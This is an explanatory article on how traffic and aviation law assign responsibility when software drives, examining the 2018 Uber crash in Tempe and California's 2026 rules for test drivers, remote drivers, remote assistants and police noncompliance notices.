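# Driver, operator, supervisor: how legal role definitions assign responsibility for autonomous systems

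## Driver, operator and supervisor as legal roles

Traffic law and aviation law place most of their duties on a person in a named role, such as the driver of a car or the pilot of an aircraft. When software takes over the work, lawmakers have to decide whether that person still holds the role, and their decision largely determines who can be prosecuted, sued or stripped of a permit after an accident. Countries differ, for example, on the role of someone who sits behind the wheel on a motorway while the car does all the driving. Germany's Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909, as now published by the federal justice ministry), counts anyone who switches on an automated driving function and uses it to control the car as its driver, even with their hands off the wheel. In Great Britain, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* calls the same person a "user-in-charge", meaning someone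 who is in a position to control a self-driving vehicle but is not controlling it. Engineers call the person in the driver's seat a passenger if the car can bring itself to a safe stop without help.

The role can also change during a trip. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary industry standard that defines engineers' terms and from which many lawmakers borrow, gives the example of a car whose software can drive by itself only on motorways. The person in the driver's seat is a driver on the way to the motorway, a passenger while the software drives, and a driver again on leaving. In the United States, the rules can also change when a car crosses a state line. According to *Highly automated vehicles* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's table of state laws, New York allows self-driving vehicles on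 its roads only for testing and requires a licensed driver inside, while Arizona requires no licensed driver for the more capable ones.

### Why the law names a person

Many national traffic codes are based on two treaties, the Geneva Convention on Road Traffic of 1949 and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic of 1968. Both center on the notion of a driver (Vellinga, 2019). In *New Technologies and Old Treaties*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith counts 133 states bound by one or both treaties by 2020. Each treaty requires a moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. The 1968 definition, in the official Dutch copy at Overheid.nl (2022), is broad and rather circular, since it does not explain what driving consists of. It defines a driver as "any person who drives a motor vehicle or other vehicle", including a cyclist, or who guides cattle, flocks or pack animals along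 a road.

Putting the duties on one human made practical sense. The person at the wheel could see the road and work the brakes, held the licence, and was usually still at the scene when the police arrived. Aviation law has the same structure. US federal aviation regulations make the "pilot in command" directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft, and each flight has only one, even when several people share the flying.

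Automation divides the driver's role among several parties. The software detects hazards and brakes, engineers elsewhere wrote it, a company holds the permit, and the person in the seat, if there is one, may not be watching the road. DeGeurin (2026), in *What happens when driverless cars break the law?*, describes some recent incidents. In Austin, as many as five robotaxis run by Waymo, the largest American operator, blocked police and emergency crews on their way to a shooting. In San Francisco, a Waymo car drove over an exploding firework with two passengers inside. A human driver would have expected trouble with the police for such acts, and DeGeurin concludes that driverless cars and human drivers now exist in "two different legal realities".

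### Criminal, civil and regulatory responsibility

A human driver's legal responsibility has criminal, civil and regulatory parts. Redefining the driver can shift any of these, but often shifts only one.

Under criminal responsibility, the state prosecutes a person for an offence, and the penalty may be a fine, a driving ban or prison. Most traffic offences, from speeding to causing death by dangerous driving, presuppose a driver, so a person who stops being the driver may no longer be liable for any of them. Criminal responsibility is also the hardest kind to transfer to a machine, because a court cannot imprison software.

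Civil responsibility concerns compensation for the injured, who can claim it in several ways. In a negligence claim, the injured person must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the damage. Under strict liability, the defendant is liable without proof of fault. German law has long held a vehicle's keeper, roughly the person or company that runs it, strictly liable. A 2017 reform doubled the maximum for personal injury in automated driving to 10 million euros, according to *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany* by the law firm CMS. A product liability claim is brought against whoever made or supplied a defective product. *Self-Driving Vehicles*, a May 2026 advisory from the American law firm Greenberg Traurig, gives examples of possible defects in a self-driving car, such as an algorithm that fails to predict what pedestrians will do, a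 faulty sensor, or poor disclosure of the conditions the car cannot handle.

Under regulatory responsibility, a company answers to the agency that lets it operate. The agency can refuse or withdraw a permit or fine the company, and the company may have to recall its vehicles. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that penalties apply once a blockage lasts more than 30 minutes. Waymo recalled 3,500 vehicles after one of its cars entered a flooded road in Texas in April 2026, and ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) links the episode to the debate over new state rules. Much of this law does not depend on there being a driver. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, which set safety requirements for the vehicles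 and a shared method of checking them, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

Suppose a robotaxi in California makes an illegal U-turn and hits a cyclist. A human driver would get a ticket. Since July 2026, police there have been able to send a notice of noncompliance to the robotaxi's manufacturer or operator, and the state's motor vehicle department considers these notices in its permit decisions, according to Greenberg Traurig. The offence is then a matter between the company and its regulator. The notice may be useful evidence for the cyclist, but negligence and product liability law still determine who pays the hospital bill. The federal SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which was before a House committee in May, would similarly leave the rules on damages as they are while requiring manufacturers to submit detailed safety cases, meaning documented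 arguments that a vehicle is safe.

Insurance rules are similarly independent of who counts as the driver. California and Georgia both let highly automated vehicles run without a licensed driver inside, but according to IIHS's table, California requires at least $5 million in liability cover, while Georgia requires no more than it does for an ordinary car. Germany went furthest in separating compensation from the question of who drives. According to the parliament's research service in *Autonomes Fahren* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), accident victims have no gap in protection because Germany retained the keeper's strict liability. The service considers it unsettled how insurers and manufacturers then divide the cost. This is a serious commercial problem, but it matters much less to victims.

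### Driver assistance and automated driving systems

Most of these rules depend on a technical distinction between software that helps a driver and software that replaces one. SAE International draws this distinction on a scale from 0 to 5. At levels 1 and 2, driver assistance software steers, controls the speed or does both, while a human must watch the road and remains the driver. From level 3 upwards, the hardware and software form an automated driving system (ADS), which can perform the whole driving task without a human, at least under set conditions. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain, which might be a mapped city centre or a motorway in slow traffic.

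| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over at a failure or limit | Person in the driver's seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Human | Human | Human | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Shared | Human | Human | Driver |
| 2, partial automation | Software | Human | Human | Driver |
| 3, conditional automation | ADS | ADS | Human, when alerted | "Fallback-ready user" |
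| 4, high automation | ADS | ADS | ADS | Passenger |
| 5, full automation | ADS, wherever a human could drive | ADS | ADS | Passenger |

The largest legal step is between levels 2 and 3, where the duty to watch the road passes from the human to the machine. AAMVA's *Guidelines for Regulating Vehicles with Automated Driving Systems* (2024), written for the officials who administer motor vehicle law in the United States and Canada, divides the scale at the same point. The British test is similar in substance but does not mention levels. It depends on whether anybody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention", according to the passage quoted in the law firm Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*.

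Level 3 is awkward because the human may look away but must respond to a transition demand, a timed request from the vehicle to take back control. If the demand comes too late or the human responds too slowly, both the manufacturer and the person in the seat may face a claim. Greenberg Traurig says some carmakers have retreated from level 3 for this reason. Mercedes-Benz and BMW announced in early 2026 that they would drop it, but the Deutscher Bundestag researchers record different reasons, high system costs and low demand. Liability may well be part of the cost, but the German case is weak evidence that the law made them withdraw.

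Three features of the scale matter when a legislature borrows it. First, the level applies to whichever function is running at the time, so one car can have a level 1 cruise control and a level 3 traffic-jam system, and its occupant can change roles by pressing a button. Second, the role depends on the design of the function, whatever the human does. In the standard's own example, a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver, though a negligent one. Third, the manufacturer determines the level. SAE International concedes that the information needed to classify a function "cannot be empirically derived", so an inspector could not reliably determine the level by watching the car in traffic. A statute that ties the human's duties to an SAE level therefore lets the manufacturer determine part of the definition. This is presumably why AAMVA complains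 of a lack of standards for what qualifies at each level and advises officials to ask for more specific information.

The standard describes the levels as "technical rather than legal", and translating them into law has sometimes been difficult. When Germany legislated for "highly or fully automated" driving in 2017, the drafters used a national scale with different steps. According to Bundestag researchers, the phrase covered only SAE level 3, although it sounds like levels 4 and 5. The government proposed replacing it with "automated", the word used in the current Act.

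### Four ways to redefine the role

Lawmakers who want to fit an ADS into rules written for humans have used four techniques.

1. They release the human from some of the driver's duties. Britain's user-in-charge, for instance, commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives itself, with exceptions.
2. They deem the machine, or its owner, to be the driver or operator. Several American states do this.
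3. They create a new supervising role. Germany requires a "technical supervisor" for vehicles that drive with nobody at the wheel, a natural person who can switch the driving function off and clear manoeuvres for the vehicle.
4. They move the duty from an individual to a company. In Britain an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or developer, answers for the way the vehicle drives, as CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains.

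One statute can combine several of these techniques, as the British Act does. It releases the user-in-charge from offences over the manner of driving, but treats the same person as the driver for the purposes of other legislation. Lawmakers also have options beyond this list. Smith suggests that a company that keeps supervising, updating and maintaining its driving software blends the work of a designer with that of an operator, and that in this sense automated vehicles "will be driven by their companies". On that view, the fourth technique would only make the law match the facts.

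The second technique is a deeming clause, a provision that treats someone or something as having a legal role regardless of the facts. The road treaties illustrate how such a clause works and what it can leave unresolved. Governments disagreed about whether a driverless car broke the treaties' rule that every vehicle must have a driver. Some held that only a human who can steer, brake and accelerate is a driver. Others thought it enough for a human to choose the destination or tell the car to stop, and still others argued that the rule did not apply to automated driving at all. The first group wanted to amend the 1968 convention. But the 1949 convention contains nearly the same rule, and its parties have never managed to adopt an amendment. A state that belonged to both could have ended up arguing that a car had a driver under one treaty and none under the other.

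The negotiators settled on wording under which the requirement of a driver "is deemed to be satisfied" while the vehicle uses an ADS that complies with the technical rules and with domestic legislation on its operation. This applies only within the state concerned. The UK government (2021) likewise described the change to Parliament as "deeming" the requirement satisfied. Because the wording leaves open whether the car actually has a driver, governments on every side of that question could sign it. The amendment took effect in July 2022.

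This clause makes the car lawful but does not make anyone the driver, so each state's own law must still determine who owes the driver's duties. Other deeming clauses do assign the role. Under the German rule from the opening example, a person who is not steering is still the driver. A clause that names the ADS as the driver needs a companion rule on who pays and who is legally responsible, because an ADS has no money and cannot go to prison.

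Without that rule, there may be an accountability gap, in which no person or company can be held responsible for a harm, although a human who caused it doing the same task would have been. The opposite failure is to blame a person for a system they barely controlled. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone.

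## The Uber test car in Arizona: who was prosecuted

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, near Phoenix. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. Uber's software was driving, and the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel while a television show streamed on her phone. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and decided they had no case against Uber.

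The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents and recommends safety measures, published the fullest account of the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB names a "probable cause" but does not assign legal blame, and a federal statute bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

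### The last six seconds

The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. It was travelling at almost exactly the 45 mph speed limit. Herzberg was crossing the road where there was no crosswalk, in the dark but under streetlights. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead.

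| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; classified as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser scanner, detects an unknown object; predicted to stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
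| 2.6 | Classified as a bicycle, soon predicted to travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path; emergency detected, braking suppressed for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends; alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned | Eyes on the road |
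| 0.02 | Disengages as Vasquez takes the wheel | Begins to steer left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had slowed a little, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not calculate that she was moving steadily across the road. It treated an unknown object as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane, so in either case it predicted that she would stay out of the car's path.

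Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. When a hazard called for very hard braking, the software waited a second while it checked the hazard or the human took over, without alerting the human that the delay had started. It then braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe. Vasquez got the alert a fifth of a second before impact, too late for anyone to react.

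But Uber required operators to watch the road with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, rather than wait for an alert. Vasquez told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet that displayed the system's status. The tablet's log showed no interaction with it at the time, and her streaming account had been playing a show since before the car left the garage. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, one lap before the crash on the same stretch of road.

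The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. The car's own video makes this look doubtful, since Herzberg emerges from the darkness only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at night could see much further than the camera had. A police officer who drove the same car towards a colleague in dark clothes holding a bicycle spotted her from 637 feet. The NTSB did not assume that an attentive driver would have seen Herzberg as early as the radar did, because the car had been coming out of a curve, where drivers tend not to look far outside their lane.

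### Uber's decisions

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It said the contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of safeguards against inattention, and traced all three to the company's inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by methamphetamine, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

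Uber had removed several protections that might have made Vasquez's lapse harmless. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic braking, both able to detect pedestrians. Uber switched them off whenever its software was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its factory system working. The car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British research centre, ran the same scenario on a track with a dummy and also found that the car stopped short or slowed significantly.

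Uber had also cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one. Until the autumn of 2017, one operator watched the road while the other recorded events on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. According to Fortune (2019), other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. A second operator could have spotted Herzberg and discouraged the driver from watching television.

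Once each car had only one operator, Uber depended on that person to follow the rule against phones. Every car had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video unless somebody had reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had watched Vasquez's footage before the crash, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy. Its rules called for dismissal, but it dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

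After the crash Uber put a second person back in each car, installed cameras that sound a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds, ended the braking delay and got Volvo's system to work alongside its own. It told the NTSB that its software of September 2018 would have identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. That result came from a simulation of a crash whose details Uber already knew, so it is little evidence of how the new software would handle a different surprise, though it suggests that the particular flaws could be fixed within months.

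### The person in the seat under Arizona law

Arizona had sought this kind of testing. In the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016), officials called the state ideal partly because "there are no special permits or licensing required". The only rules specific to self-driving cars came from Governor Doug Ducey's executive orders.

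Ducey's first order, in August 2015, allowed only employees, contractors or other people authorised by the developer to operate test vehicles. Its conditions, as reproduced by the law firm Snell & Wilmer, required individuals operating the vehicles to hold a driving licence and an operator to be able "to direct the vehicle's movement if assistance is required". The firm took this to mean a licensed driver in the car, while the NTSB understood that the person could also be outside it. The quoted conditions do not mention a location, which favours the NTSB's reading. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation* describes the human's task as to "monitor and operate" the vehicle. On any of these readings, a person whose main job was to watch the software was still operating the car.

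The second order, signed on 1 March 2018, seventeen days before the crash, set separate rules for cars with and without a person inside. A developer that wanted to run empty cars had to declare in writing that the cars met federal safety standards or had an exemption, and that they could bring themselves to a safe state if the system failed. The operator of such a car could be a company, and the Arizona Daily Star reported that the operator could receive a citation even if it was the corporation that built the vehicle. Ducey's staff told Phoenix New Times that if a fully autonomous test vehicle negligently killed someone, the company could be criminally liable "just like a person".

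For cars with someone inside, the order added no safety conditions to the existing law, which was written for drivers. Arizona requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting pedestrians, even those crossing where they should not, and forbids anyone to watch broadcast television "while a person is driving a motor vehicle". Neither order had a deeming clause that moved these duties to the software or to Uber when a human sat at the wheel, so Vasquez kept the driver's role by default. Her lawyers could reasonably have argued at a trial that she was not "driving" in the sense of the television rule while software steered.

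Because Uber's test cars always had an operator inside, the company did not have to file the written declaration, and it never did. This probably made little difference to safety, because the state had no process for checking whether the declarations were true. But having an operator in the seat both excused Uber from making promises to the state and meant that a person in the car owed the ordinary duties of a driver.

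Eight days after the crash, Ducey told the transport department to suspend Uber's testing. The state did not change its rules in response, and in November 2019 other developers could still test exactly as Uber had. In 2021 the legislature wrote much of the 2018 order into statute, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*. A summary by the Arizona House of Representatives describes a new procedure for suspending an autonomous vehicle's registration, with a hearing and a right to judicial review.

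### The decisions to charge

Tempe is in Maricopa County, whose prosecutors had a conflict of interest because they had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to Yavapai County. The county attorney there, Polk (2019), wrote in a one-page letter of 4 March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether she found the evidence too weak or thought the law did not apply to a company in Uber's position. She made the decision eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings on Uber's safety culture.

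Once Uber was out of the case, there was no longer a conflict of interest, so Polk sent the file back to Maricopa County. She thought the collision video probably misrepresented the events, and recommended an expert analysis of what Vasquez, in the driver's seat, "would or should have seen that night".

Maricopa County prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. The offence carried at least a year in prison, according to ABC15, a Phoenix television station. In Arizona, negligent homicide means causing a death through criminal negligence, and a person need not be a driver to commit it. Her legal role still mattered because it helped establish what care she owed to people on the road. Uber's procedures required her to watch the road, and nothing in traffic law suggested that anyone else in the car would do so.

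Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment before trial on 28 July 2023, more than five years after the crash, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Newsday (2023) reported. Under the agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed the probation. Endangerment means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of death or injury, so her conviction does not establish that she caused Herzberg's death. A guilty plea also sets no precedent, and no court had to rule on whether a safety driver is "driving", whether Uber's design choices reduced her guilt, or whether a company can commit homicide through a car that drives itself.

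Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme soon after the crash, according to Fortune (2019). Because of the settlement, no judge or jury decided how much of the harm was Uber's responsibility in the civil case either. The company also lost its testing permission, but only Vasquez was prosecuted.

### Two readings of Vasquez's responsibility

On one reading, Vasquez was hired to watch the road and did not. She had completed at least three weeks of training, which covered jaywalking pedestrians, and had driven the route 73 times with the software on. She knew that Uber banned phones, and the NTSB ruled out fatigue, inexperience and intoxication. Her attention had not simply drifted, since she started the show before the car reached a public road. A bus driver who did this would expect to face prosecution, and there seems to be little reason to treat an employee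 more gently when her main task was to pay attention.

On the other reading, her role made her answerable for decisions made by people above her. Uber designed a car that could not anticipate a jaywalker, disabled the braking system that might have compensated, and then relied on one person to notice. The NTSB considered her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that seldom fails. People are known to be poor at this kind of monitoring. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that the crash was "predictable and avoidable", and saw the same complacency in Uber's managers, who removed the second operator because the tests were going well. *The Wild, Wild West*, DeArman's 2019 article in the *Arizona Law Review*, examines the responsibility of the governor's office alongside Uber's, and argues that the state invited an immature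 technology without much thought for its dangers.

The first reading explains why Vasquez was charged but not why she was the only one. She was not quite a moral crumple zone, because she probably could have stopped the car. But Uber had more warning than she did. By February 2018 it had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, which meant that its last safeguard was failing regularly. It still went on testing at 45 mph with one person in each car and hardly anyone checking the video. A jury could have considered whether that was criminal negligence without excusing Vasquez.

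## California's permits: test drivers, remote drivers and remote assistants

In 2012, six years before the crash in Tempe, California's legislature passed Section 38750 of the Vehicle Code, which defines the "operator" of a self-driving car as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who causes the autonomous technology to engage. The definition is easy to apply to a test car with an employee at the wheel. Someone in Rafaela Vasquez's position would have been the operator while the software steered, whatever she was looking at.

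The operator of an empty car is harder to identify, because several people could be said to have engaged the technology. A passenger taps a button on a phone, and a company dispatcher may have put the car into service that morning. The Vehicle Code also counts companies as persons, so the operator of a robotaxi could be Waymo itself. That is probably the most sensible reading, but section 38750 does not state it explicitly. A private owner who sent an empty car to fetch a child from school would more clearly be the operator, despite having no more influence over its driving than a taxi passenger has.

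Police write traffic tickets to drivers, and being the operator does not make someone the driver. California has since dealt with this problem mostly through the permits that companies need to test self-driving cars or run them commercially.

### The roles in the 2026 rules

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits. A company normally starts with a permit to test with a person at the wheel, then gets one to test without a person at the wheel, and then applies for a deployment permit, which allows commercial service. In June 2026, thirty-six companies held permits to test with a person at the wheel, and six had received permits to test without one, according to the California State Assembly's hearing paper, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

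On 28 April 2026 the California DMV replaced most of its rules. The final text, the *Order to Adopt*, defines seven roles that matter for responsibility.

| Role | Who holds it | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | A person who drives or physically controls the car while it is not in autonomous mode | Ordinary traffic law applies |
| Autonomous vehicle test driver | A person in the driver's seat of a test car who monitors the road and the system and can take over immediately | Must obey traffic law even while the software drives |
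| Remote driver | A person elsewhere who does some or all of the driving in real time | Needs a state permit and a good driving record |
| Remote assistant | A person elsewhere who advises the car or gives it new goals or tasks | Needs training and a driving licence |
| Passenger | An occupant with no part in operating the car while the technology is engaged | No driving duties |
| End user | The registered owner or lessee, if that is not the manufacturer | Keeps the owner's role apart from the manufacturer's |
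| Manufacturer | Whoever builds a self-driving vehicle or installs the technology in an existing one | Holds the permit and receives police notices |

Under the definition of a passenger, ordering a car or choosing where it goes does not count as engaging the technology, so a robotaxi's customer is not its operator, even when the car is empty. The DMV added the term "end user" after companies and others commented on its draft, to distinguish owners' duties from manufacturers'. The distinction will matter more if people start buying cars that can drive with nobody inside.

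The California DMV also narrowed the definition of a manufacturer in response to comments. Its draft rules, *Express Terms*, extended the term to companies that control the manufacturer or share a parent with it. The adopted text drops that extension and returns to the older definition. A company such as General Motors, which owned the robotaxi developer Cruise, would therefore not count as the manufacturer of Cruise's vehicles merely because it controlled Cruise.

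The DMV uses SAE International's automation levels to decide which vehicles need a permit, so a manufacturer could try to avoid the rules by describing its system as driver assistance. The department can disagree, because it may classify a vehicle using any relevant information, including demonstrations by the manufacturer, reports from other agencies and media coverage.

### Test drivers

Under the DMV's definition, a person in the vehicle is its driver only "when it is not operating in the autonomous mode". Once the software takes over, even the employee behind the wheel is not the driver. Taken alone, this definition could free test drivers from the duties that traffic law places on drivers. Section 227.32 prevents that by requiring them to obey all traffic law in either mode, except where safety requires otherwise. A California test driver who watched a television show would therefore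 be unlikely to succeed by arguing that the software was driving, an argument Vasquez might have made in Arizona.

The same section also binds the manufacturer, which may test only with drivers who meet the conditions. A driver's lapse can therefore count against the manufacturer's permit too. Arizona had no testing permit in 2018, so Uber did not risk losing one there.

One condition requires the test driver either to have "situational awareness" of the system and the road or to be actively monitoring the vehicle and able to take over at once. Read literally, this would let a company argue that a driver who was generally aware of the situation did not have to be watching. That argument is weak because, under the definition in the table, a test driver is expected to monitor the road in any case.

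Test drivers must have held a licence for three years, with no more than one violation point on it. They must not have been at fault in an accident that injured or killed someone, or have been convicted of driving under the influence in the past ten years. The manufacturer gives the DMV each driver's name, trains the drivers, monitors their records and removes anyone who stops qualifying. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV suspended the permit of the developer Pony.ai over safety violations involving its test drivers.

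A clean record would have done little to prevent the Tempe crash, though. California's rules do not specifically require a second employee in the car or a camera that checks where the driver is looking, the two precautions Uber adopted afterward.

### Advising a car and driving it from elsewhere

Until 2026, California used one term, "remote operator", for the person who engaged and monitored a driverless test car and could talk to its occupants over a communication link. This person might or might not be able to drive the car. The title could apply both to an employee who steered a car through a junction with a joystick and to one who only responded to its requests for guidance.

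The DMV now distinguishes remote drivers from remote assistants. A remote driver performs part or all of the driving task in real time, which includes steering, braking, accelerating and changing gear. A remote assistant gives the car information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage, and may also give it a new goal or task, but does not drive.

Suppose a robotaxi stops behind a delivery van blocking its lane. A remote assistant looks at the camera images and tells the car it may go around. The car then chooses the path, waits for a gap and brakes if a cyclist appears. A remote driver would do those things personally. If the car hit the cyclist, the software would have been driving in the first case and the remote driver in the second.

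The distinction between remote driving and remote assistance is less clear than the example suggests. An assistant's advice can decide the outcome, for instance if the assistant tells a car that a closed lane is open and the car acts on it. Assistants must also be able to immobilise a car and bring it to a controlled stop in its path, which comes close to braking. The DMV's distinction depends on who performs the driving task from moment to moment, rather than on whose judgement caused an accident.

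Industry helped to shape California's distinction between remote drivers and remote assistants. In its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), the California DMV said it was aligning its terms with SAE International's standard. Companies replied that the proposed requirements for both roles did not match industry standards. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, it amended both definitions to address these concerns.

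The assistant's role narrowed slightly before the rules were adopted. An earlier version had assistants "provide a command" that would bring the car to a safe stop. In the adopted text, they alert the system that it needs to fall back to a safe stop, which the software then carries out. This fairly describes how SAE International divides the work. It also suits the companies, because an assistant who commands less is harder to treat as a driver.

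The two roles carry quite different entry conditions.

| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Individual state permit | Yes | Not required |
| Driving licence | Valid for the vehicle type, held for three years | Valid |
| Limits on violations, accidents and drink-driving | Same as for test drivers | None |
| Training and certification | For each type of driving task | For each type of request |
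| Plan to reduce fatigue | Yes | Not required |
| Must be able to stop the car and follow police commands | Yes | Yes |

Neither remote drivers nor remote assistants have an equivalent of the test driver's duty to obey all traffic law. This may not matter much for remote drivers. When one of them takes over the whole driving task, the car is no longer in autonomous mode, so the remote driver seems to fit the DMV's ordinary definition of a driver. It is less clear whether that definition fits a human who controls only the brakes while the software steers, which also counts as remote driving.

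A remote assistant has no general duty under traffic law, but must follow police commands during a stop and instructions from emergency crews. The company must remove an assistant who no longer qualifies. If bad advice led to a crash, the company's permit could be at risk and the victim could sue. The assistant might still be charged with gross carelessness under general criminal law, but not with offences that apply only to drivers. This seems reasonable for someone who sees the road through a camera for a few seconds, but much then depends on whether the DMV holds the company responsible for how it staffs the job.

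The rules do not set a ratio of assistants to cars. Companies must explain how they decide how many assistants to have available, and the DMV can consider the explanation. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights, and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes, according to the California State Assembly. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer such calls within 30 seconds, with staff who know the car's situation. This requirement responds directly to the failure, but a company could meet it and still take much longer to move a car.

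Remote staff may also work abroad, and the DMV confirmed to the Assembly committee that it accepts foreign driving licences for them. If a remote driver overseas ran a red light in San Francisco, the company's records would name the driver, but a Californian officer would have little chance of serving them with a ticket. The state also does not limit remote drivers' hours unless they drive heavy vehicles, whereas a taxi driver must take a long break after 12 hours of driving.

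### A notice instead of a ticket

In 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, saw a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn. The car pulled over for their lights and siren, and the officers spoke to a Waymo representative through its communication system. They could not issue a ticket because there was no human driver and their forms did not cover driverless cars, according to Particle News' *California police pull over driverless Waymo after illegal U-turn exposing ticketing gap*.

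In 2024 the legislature had already passed a law for this situation, AB 1777, which created the notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance. However, police could not use the law until 1 July 2026.

1. A police officer sees an apparent traffic violation by a car in autonomous mode. The officer does not have to stop the car.
2. The officer fills in a form with the alleged violation, the date, time and place, the number plate, and confirmation that the technology was engaged. If the driving posed a danger to others, the officer can mark the notice for priority review.
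3. After a stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or gives it to a company representative who comes to the scene. Without a stop, the officer sends copies to the manufacturer and the DMV within 72 hours.
4. The manufacturer must submit the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or 24 hours if it is marked for priority.
5. The DMV reviews the incident. It can demand video and sensor data, and then decides what the company must do.

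Under the current rules, the officers in San Bruno could have left a notice in the car, and Waymo would have had three days to report the U-turn to the state. After a traffic stop, the officer does not have to send the DMV a copy. The California State Assembly noted that it was unclear how police could check that a company had passed a notice on. Any count of notices from such stops would therefore depend on what the companies submitted.

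A notice carries no automatic fine and no points. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that police could now "cite" companies for moving violations, and KTVU's headline, *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*, went a little further. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* described the change as shifting responsibility from "nonexistent drivers" to manufacturers. This is right as far as the regulator is concerned, but the hearing paper found "no specified penalties" for a notice and described the DMV's response to one as unclear.

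The department has broad formal powers to request more information, restrict a company's operations, or suspend or revoke its permit. The grounds for suspension include a breach of the autonomous vehicle rules and an unreasonable risk to safety, so a single illegal U-turn may not be enough. The sanction for reporting the U-turn late is clearer, because California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) warns that a late notice may lead to restriction, suspension or revocation.

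The notice also has a gap, since it covers only violations in autonomous mode. If a remote driver had steered the Waymo car through the U-turn, the officers would again have had to look for a driver to ticket, this time one outside the car.

### Fines or permits

Traffic penalties suit individuals, which complicates some people's proposal to send companies the same tickets that human drivers get. A fine that hurts a commuter means little to a company such as Waymo, and points work by threatening a personal licence that a company does not have. It is also unclear how to count points. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, so if every violation counted against one corporate licence, a fleet much safer than human drivers could lose it quickly. Counting points separately for each car would ignore the software that the cars share.

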